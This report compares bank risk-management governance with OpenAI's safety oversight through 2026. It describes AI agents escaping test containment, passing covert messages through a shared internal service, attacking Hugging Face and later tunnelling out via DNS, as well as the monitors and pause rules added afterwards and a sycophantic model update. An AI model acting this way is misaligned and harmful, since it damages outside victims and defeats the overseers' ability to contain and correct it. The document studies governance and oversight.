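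Supervisors are also paying less attention to how banks organise their checks. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve changed its ratings so that a large holding company can count as well managed despite one deficient grade, for example in governance and controls. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted rules that tell examiners to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, as Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported. According to Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, the higher threshold for formal criticism leaves banks with more of the responsibility for managing risk. Examiners will probably criticise a profitable bank with a timid risk department less than they would have a few years ago.

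The FDIC's October 2023 governance proposal, published in the Federal Register, noted that reviews of that year's bank failures had found poor governance and risk management among the causes. The agency withdrew the proposal in March 2025.

### Evidence that independence matters

The best-known study in favour of strong risk departments is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), which followed about 70 large, listed US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. Ellul and Yerramilli used public filings to build an index of each risk department's strength. The index included whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

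Their main outcome was tail risk, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their shares and profits held up better. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next. However, the index combines several features into a single statistical score, so a board could not easily use it to estimate how much a new reporting line would reduce risk.

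*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares US banks' share returns and returns on equity during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly smaller losses than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as the share of independent directors, had little relationship with performance and sometimes a negative one. The result on reporting lines is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI safety team to report to the board. But the study measures returns to shareholders, who don't bear all the costs when a bank fails, and most of the evidence comes from a single crisis.

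Neither study can settle whether strong risk departments make banks safer or cautious banks create strong risk departments. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between banks. That comparison can still mislead if a new, more cautious chief executive both promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest assets. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2012) found that banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian debt crisis also tended to do badly a decade later. This suggests that some banks have a persistent willingness to take risks, which the strength of their risk departments may only reflect.

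A legal requirement provides a better test, because it makes banks adopt a structure whether or not they are cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required many US holding companies to set up board risk committees. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), found that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argued that the committees may still have done their job, since a good committee helps the bank take the amount of risk it wants, which may be a lot. That is a reasonable defence for a bank, but the public would have little reason to be reassured by an AI safety team that did the same for its company.

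*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of the new, riskier derivatives. The paper suggested that the appointment reassured other managers, who then policed themselves less, and that the new risk officers favoured maximising returns within the rules. This result does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's, since having a risk officer is different from having a powerful one. Together, the studies suggest that status and access to the board probably help, but they offer little support for the idea that creating a post or committee is enough.

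### Silicon Valley Bank: eight months without a chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its deposits grew very quickly in 2020 and 2021, and the bank put much of the money into long-dated bonds that paid low fixed rates. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

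The bank's chief risk officer stepped down in April 2022, and a successor did not start until around the end of the year. Regulation YY required the holding company to appoint a chief risk officer but set no limit on how long the post could stay empty. The OCC's stricter standards did not apply, because the bank had a state charter and the Federal Reserve supervised it.

The vacancy does not seem to be the main explanation, because the bank had bought most of the bonds while it still had a chief risk officer. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), it had also been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The vacancy did leave the bank without a senior person whose job was to object while the losses were growing and could still be limited.

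In April 2022, the bank made a decision that resembles what model validators are supposed to catch. Its model showed that the bank was over its limit for interest-rate risk. Instead of reducing the risk, the bank changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place. The estimated risk fell, although the bank still owned the same bonds. In its review, the Federal Reserve judged the new assumption poorly supported and criticised the bank for linking executives' pay to short-term profits.

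The case has since become evidence for both sides of the argument over bank supervision. The OCC's Federal Register notice proposing to narrow the heightened standards cites testimony from a 2023 congressional hearing on the failures, in which Jeremy Newell said that supervisors concentrated on processes instead of banks' financial condition. This criticism has some merit, because supervisors found weaknesses in the bank's board oversight, risk management and internal audit in May 2022 but did not force it to reduce its exposure in time. But the faulty process also kept the exposure hidden from the people who should have acted on it, and an examiner who looked only at the bank's 2021 profits would have seen a very successful business.

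### The London Whale: a risk model changed under pressure

JPMorgan Chase had independent model validators, but in January 2012 they approved a bad model. London traders in the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up large positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of the traders became known as the London Whale because the positions were big enough to move the market.

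In mid-January, these positions helped push the whole bank over its limit for value at risk. The investment office was already developing a new model that would produce a lower figure, and its managers pressed for quick approval. The new model came into use at the end of the month and cut the office's value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders hadn't sold anything. They then increased their positions, and the portfolio lost about $6.2 billion in 2012.

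The bank's own investigation, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), explains how the model passed validation. Its designer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimate of how much prices moved. The validators knew about the manual spreadsheets but approved the model on the understanding that the investment office would automate the process. They also did little testing of the model against past results. The task force found some evidence that the validators had hurried because of pressure from the investment office, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

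SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and on paper the validators met its main condition because they belonged to a separate group from the model's designer. But they seem to have lacked influence. A validator with enough standing would have told the office to keep the old model and stay within its limit until the new one worked. The task force reached a similar conclusion about the risk managers assigned to the investment office, some of whom did not feel independent enough to question the traders' strategy or escalate their concerns.

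The bank had other warnings besides the old model's. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers generally responded by raising the limit, disputing the measure or waiting. In May the bank went back to the old model and published a corrected first-quarter figure that was almost twice the original.

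An AI developer could make the same mistake with a safety test. If a model scores above a danger threshold just before launch, someone will probably argue that the test is too pessimistic, and they may be right. The JPMorgan case suggests that the company should be more suspicious of changing the test then than at any other time, and should keep reporting the old test's result alongside the new one.

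### Schuett's proposals for AI developers

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies should adopt the banks' division of work. Research and product teams would form the first line and be responsible for the risks of what they build. The second line would include specialists in risk management and compliance, who would advise those teams, set the procedures and challenge their assessments. Internal auditors would check both lines and report to the board. Schuett's main argument is that this division helps a company find risks that no team covers because each assumes another is responsible.

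In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett focused on the third line, internal audit. Internal auditors could tell a board whether the company's safety practices work, which the board would otherwise learn mainly from the managers in charge of those practices. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett acknowledged that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are only useful if they can recognise a bad practice. Schuett relied mostly on evidence from other industries, not on trials at AI companies.

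The scheme is hard to apply to existing safety teams. A team that develops a safeguard, tests it and then advises on whether it is good enough does both first-line and second-line work. Moving the whole team to the second line would separate it from the engineers whose help and information it needs. The approach SR 11-7 allowed for validation is probably more practical. The people closest to the model do much of the testing, and someone with no stake in the launch reviews that testing.

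Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines model had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. JPMorgan's experience fits this description well. The commission's complaint is mainly about lines that existed only on paper, though, so it could equally support the stronger rules on pay, dismissal and board access that regulators introduced after the crisis.

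AI developers also lack some of the things that make the system workable in banks, most obviously an agreed measure of risk. A bank's board can set a limit in dollars, and anyone can see when the bank has exceeded it, although people can manipulate the figure, as they did in the London Whale case. No comparable number exists for the chance that a model will help someone to make a biological weapon. Developers use test scores as substitutes, but they disagree about which tests to use and what score should cause alarm. The lack of an agreed measure weakens the second line more than the third, because auditors can still check whether staff ran the promised tests on the version that the company released, and whether the precautions described to the board exist.

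The lack of a supervisor is harder to answer. Under the Basel principles, a bank that dismisses its risk chief should explain why to a supervisor who can examine its books. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, argued that banks' internal lines are too weak on their own, partly because second-line staff often lack independence and expertise. They wanted supervisors and external auditors to act as a fourth line and regularly exchange information with the internal auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for a similar division of risk duties, but no AI developer has anything like the teams of examiners who work full-time on a single large bank, so an AI company's auditor who is overruled by the board has few outside bodies to appeal to.

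Staffing is the other practical problem. Few people can competently criticise the safety evidence for a frontier model, and many of them already work for the companies that build them or would like to. A developer that moves its best safety researchers into audit loses their work on the safeguards, while conventional auditors may check that the paperwork is complete but miss a badly designed experiment. The OCC lets banks use an outside party for the annual review of their risk framework, alone or alongside internal audit, and an AI developer could do the same. Its own auditors would still need enough expertise to judge the outsiders' work.

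## OpenAI: who decides on training, internal use and release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff assesses a new model and makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can stop the release. Functional safety assessors lack this power, and banking rules do not require risk chiefs to have it. The committee's chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. Much less is public about what the committee did in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and OpenAI twice paused training.

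### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. For each, it describes two levels. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing danger, while one at the Critical level would create an unprecedented danger.

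In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that would be useful to an attacker. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

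The level determines what OpenAI must do, and when. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and adequate security during development. If it is High for cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against misbehaviour by the model before using it on a large scale internally. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be, so the framework requires it to halt further development of any Critical model until it has.

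The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, runs this process. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could lead to severe harm. It also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) identifies the final decision-maker as the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

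Suppose the group finds that a model is High for biology and that its filters let through too many dangerous requests, so it recommends spending another month on the filters. Altman can accept the delay or launch on schedule. The committee can then ask for the evidence and insist on the extra month, but only if it learns about the disagreement before the launch.

The advisory group has a lot of control over how OpenAI describes a danger, but it can only advise on what the company does about it. Its independence is also limited, because the company leaders who make the recommendation presumably answer, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive who will accept or reject it. An assessor in that position would probably not qualify as an independent organisation under the IEC's functional safety standard, which requires such an organisation to have separate management and resources.

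The framework also has an exception for competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. The argument for the exception is that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available. But the exception also lets one company's poor decision weaken another's rules, and a safety team that correctly identifies a danger may then have to argue about what a competitor has done.

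The April 2025 version of the framework is old by the standards of the field. OpenAI promises in it to review the framework at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found that this version was still the latest 17 months later. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document. It was still using the old levels in November, when it rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI (2026) had published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet new laws, but it did not replace the older framework.

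### The committee's power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay launches in September 2024. Peters of The Verge listed its members at the time as Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee would oversee launches with the full board.

The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control, with a 26% stake and the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware permitted the change in return for 20 concessions. Under the memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can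 require OpenAI to change safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

Without that last provision, the committee could do little more than check whether the company had followed its own rules. Managers at JPMorgan's investment office got under a risk limit by changing the model that measured risk, and a developer could similarly revise a test or reinterpret a threshold. The memorandum lets the committee object even then, and lets it act on dangers that the thresholds don't cover.

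It is less clear how far the committee's power extends beyond releases. Not For Private Gain cites an approval right over company actions "relating to safety and security", but notes that OpenAI has not explained which actions this includes or published the contract that defines the right. The committee may therefore be able to stop a training run or withdraw a model from staff use, or it may only be able to stop a release. The difference mattered in 2026, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for that summer's break-in.

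The restructuring also obliges the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. This is a stronger duty than the directors of most companies have. It is hard for outsiders to enforce, because a director who wants to launch for commercial reasons can usually argue that launching serves the mission.

Kolter testified about how the committee had used its powers in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many others, he said, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review ended up delaying the model. Kolter also said that the committee had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

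Kolter's sworn testimony is the best available evidence that the committee does more than receive briefings. But he was a director of an organisation on trial for neglecting its mission, so he had a reason to present the oversight as active. The public also does not know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why, so it cannot tell, for example, a week's delay to finish paperwork from a three-month delay because a safeguard had failed.

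The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when Altman wants to launch and the committee refuses.

### Two launches before the memorandum

OpenAI's earlier record shows why formal authority might not be enough. The company launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team said the tests had been completed, but this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

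The employees were anonymous, and the rushed tests are not known to have missed a serious danger. But even with full access to the model, the team had little control over how long it could examine it. An advisory body's recommendation is useful only if the schedule leaves time to act on unfavorable findings.

In the second case, an April 2025 update to the same model made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed users' bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the following month that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a limited trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test that specifically measured flattery, and it decided to rely on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release and later called the decision to launch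 a mistake.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this explanation, since outsiders would probably never have heard about the testers' doubts otherwise. It is less clear how much weight those doubts deserved at the time, because testers presumably also have vague misgivings about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI did not say how often. Still, the company asked experts for their judgement and then overruled them on the basis of what users enjoyed, which was a poor way to detect a fault that users might enjoy. OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems of this kind block future launches, even when its metrics looked good.

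Flattery is not one of the three tracked abilities, so the problem would not have reached the High or Critical level. Under the later memorandum, the committee could have halted the update anyway, but it would have needed to know what the testers had said.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The models were working as agents, meaning each copy pursued a task over many steps with little human help.

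OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another and from the internet. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how they got round both restrictions through a shared internal service that supplied software components. They wrote files to the service, used those files as a message board, and reached the internet through it.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, which draws largely on OpenAI's disclosures, the agents had been using the message board since May 12. A team at OpenAI noticed the board that month but did not understand its significance. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt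 it, which incidentally erased the message board. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over one weekend. They ran code on the company's live servers, stole credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and it found out only because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

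OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading a model's written reasoning on these evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskier. Part of the mistake was therefore classifying these evaluations as less risky. Carmakers try to prevent this kind of mistake by having their most independent reviewers check the initial grading of a hazard.

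Not For Private Gain calls the attack foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, since the people who saw the message board in May and the alert in June each had only part of the evidence. The decision to resume testing on July 7 is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI had opened a security investigation and knew that its agents had crashed an internal service.

The Preparedness Framework's decision path was not much help here because it centres on whether to release a model, while the important decisions in June and July were about whether to keep running a test. OpenAI later said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation, but it is not known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If the committee heard about them only after the attack, it could demand changes but could not have prevented the attack.

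### Astra and the summer pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then examined these workloads one at a time and let some resume under tighter controls.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra but still planned to release it. Axios suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

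On August 18, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest planned run. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, which gave its safety researchers some priority over colleagues working on the model's capabilities.

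The company also expanded its monitoring. Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they conclusively rule out a real breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

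This rule gives staff something close to the authority to stop a single run. It also changes the default when they are unsure. In June, responders let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the August rule, at least for the most serious kind of alert, they could have let it continue only if they established that the alert was false.

The slowdown was short. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and by September 11 Astra was on sale. At most five weeks passed between the first warning and the launch.

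It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation throughout August, under security requirements that it was still introducing. It could argue that these requirements specified the necessary safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised them, although OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the Critical level.

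Both descriptions are probably accurate. The company did slow down and strengthen its safeguards, at considerable cost. But the halt rule was supposed to ensure that the standard was set before OpenAI had a valuable model ready to launch. Because OpenAI was writing the standard and preparing the launch in the same month, it had an obvious incentive to choose a standard that Astra could meet.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, viewed the pause favourably. She argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that the length of a delay matters less than whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally. OpenAI did face market pressure. Siddiqui (2026),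 in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Astra used so much computing power after its launch that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. At the same time, Altman was discussing with staff whether rival developers might agree to a voluntary pause.

### The September pause

On September 20, an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found another way to reach outside the training environment. The environment still allowed DNS requests, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. The agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot through these requests.

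The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. This was much better than in July, when the company learned of an attack from its victim. But it was still slow if the alert was in the most serious class, for which the August rule gave staff only 30 minutes to rule out a breach.

OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It investigated the gap and blocked this route at two independent layers. The response covered much more than the single run in which the agent had escaped, which suggests that someone with authority over the whole research programme took the incident seriously. Nobody outside the company had reported any damage, so it was not simply reacting to bad publicity.

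In late October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company used its strongest models to attack its new defences. The models looked for ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that are supposed to contain whatever runs on them), reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. Such tests give a safety team evidence that it could not get from design documents, but OpenAI still chooses the tests and decides when the results are good enough.

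### Safety cases and the November rules

While the September pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed that developers document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new AI abilities emerge unpredictably. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

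In June, OpenAI's responders asked whether they had enough evidence of danger to stop the evaluation. A safety case would instead require the team that wanted to continue to argue that this was safe before continuing, and a reviewer could reject the argument for leaving something out. But the team that writes a safety case usually knows far more than the reviewer. In a well-written case for the July 7 restart, the team might have said that OpenAI had repaired the service, and a reviewer without access to the agents' logs could easily have accepted the argument.

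On November 18, OpenAI brought its new rules together in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. Before a model can move to the next stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model to behave well. It trains its frontier models without live internet access. A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. If Control Room itself fails, output from frontier research models stops too.
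- Staff use is the first stage at which the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can detect it when it misbehaves. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work.
- Before public release, the company runs further tests, examines the alerts from staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

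The review before staff use is probably the most valuable change. Previously, the framework's main decision came at release, when a model might already have been in use inside the company for weeks. The new arrangement is closer to functional safety, which requires an assessment before the hazard is present.

The rules are less clear about who conducts these reviews. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them. The word "may" allows a review without the group. If the researchers who want to move a model forward can also approve the move, the review is only a self-assessment. The group has a definite role when employees propose that the company publish an incident, because it settles any disagreement.

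According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said it had already delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because they did not yet meet its safety standards. OpenAI acknowledged that asking for stronger evidence slows releases.

### Who made the decisions in 2026

OpenAI usually attributes decisions on training, internal use and release to the company as a whole. The framework indicates who should have made some of them, but not whether the process worked as described.

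| Decision | Who is known to have made it | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the evaluation after the June 27 alert | Incident responders advised that it need not stop | Did anyone tell the Safety Advisory Group? |
| Resume cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 | OpenAI | Who approved this, and on what evidence? |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold the largest run | OpenAI; Altman defended the decision publicly | Did the advisory group recommend it, or the committee require it? |
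| Rate Astra as Critical | The advisory group, under the framework | Did anyone disagree? |
| Restart the largest run on August 28 | OpenAI | Who judged that the new safeguards were sufficient? |
| Release Astra in September | Altman or a delegate, under the framework | What did the advisory group recommend, and did the committee ask for changes? |
| Pause training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI, after its monitors detected the escape | Who extended the pause beyond one run, and who ended it? |
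| Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Was this one of the committee's delays, or did managers decide by themselves? |

The pauses are good evidence that someone at OpenAI could stop valuable work for safety reasons, but weak evidence about the independence of the safety function, because a chief executive worried about a model can stop it without any independent adviser. A case where the advisory group or the committee wanted to stop and the chief executive did not would be more informative, but no such case is public.

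### Is the committee a working check?

The case for the committee rests on its legal powers and Kolter's testimony. The committee can halt a release that the company's own rules would allow, and it has requested delays at least twice. Kolter is a director of the foundation but has no seat on the company's board. The restructuring terms required a second such director within a year, and in September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

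Critics object that almost all the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board, so they have to supervise decisions they may have helped to make. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, considered the memorandum better than earlier proposals for the restructuring, but told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who recently joined both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. An auditor with a similar connection to a client would have to explain it, though the connection does not mean that either director would ignore a danger.

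Appointing more directors who sit only on the foundation's board would only partly solve the problem. The foundation plans to spend its wealth on charity, and its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. A director with no personal interest in OpenAI's profits might still hesitate to support a delay that would reduce the money available for charity.

The events of November 2023 showed that staff and investors can make a board's formal power very hard to use. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, so it did not test the board's power over a dangerous model. A request to delay one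 release would also provoke much less resistance than removing a chief executive.

The committee's dependence on management for information is probably a more serious weakness than the overlap between the boards. Kolter testified that the committee had requested delays, which would be unlikely if the overlapping directors simply did what management wanted. But even a completely independent committee cannot ask about a message board that nobody has mentioned to it. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. When the committee gained its authority in 2024, company leaders were to brief it.

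Banks have a partial remedy for this, since the Basel principles give auditors and risk officers direct access to the board. OpenAI could similarly give the committee its own technical staff, with access to test results and incident logs, and require the advisory group to tell the committee whenever leadership rejects a recommendation. It could do this without changing the restructuring terms, because it is already obliged to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs.

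More disclosure would also help outsiders judge how well the committee works. The restructuring terms require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to explain in that report when the committee used its powers and what the committee knew about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. EconoTimes reported on November 18, the day OpenAI published its new rules, that California's attorney general had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and was seeking a court order to require safeguards.

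## OpenAI: where the safety teams sit and what protects their staff

OpenAI has closed, merged or divided several safety teams since 2024, and in autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee rely on safety staff for evidence. The quality of that evidence depends partly on who the staff report to, how much computing power they get and what happens to them when they disagree.

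### Superalignment and the 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

Computing power is a form of access because weights are of little use to researchers who cannot run or retrain the model. Suppose a safety team suspects that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. It might need to train ten copies, half with the method and half without, and run each on thousands of tasks. If it has enough chips to train only one copy, it can't tell whether the method caused the behaviour. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant for independent research on alignment (making AI systems do what people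 intend), it noted that some of this research is hard for outsiders to do because it requires frontier models and a lot of computing power.

Half a dozen people who knew the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. The team had to rely on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The vice president of research told the team of these refusals, so the leaders of the research organisation had a large say in what the safety team could investigate.

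These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. But Leike said publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The 20% was a share of OpenAI's computing power as of July 2023, so if that power had since grown tenfold, the company could have kept its promise with 2% of the new total. The New Yorker's figure might therefore sound worse than it was, but Kahn's sources still found a large shortfall when they compared the team's allocation with the July 2023 amount.

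Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Another said the team had struggled from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to win the team its share. That share would have depended less on one person's support if a written budget had specified the amount.

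Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by emphasising rigorous tests of current models and a "very tight feedback loop". That summer, Senator Schatz's office (2024) asked in a letter whether the company still planned to honour the 20% promise.

OpenAI has since committed a lot of computing power to safety work of that kind, including the monitoring it introduced in August 2026. Such monitoring probably gets computing power more easily than Superalignment's research did, because the company needs it to keep using its current models. Research on a danger that may be years away needs chips that could go to the next product, and delaying it another quarter causes no visible problems.

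### The teams that followed

Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. That October, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. Mission Alignment, a small team that promoted the company's mission to staff and the public, ended in early 2026. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist and had left the company by August. Neither team ran the main tests for dangerous abilities, so closing them probably affected launch decisions less than the changes that came next.

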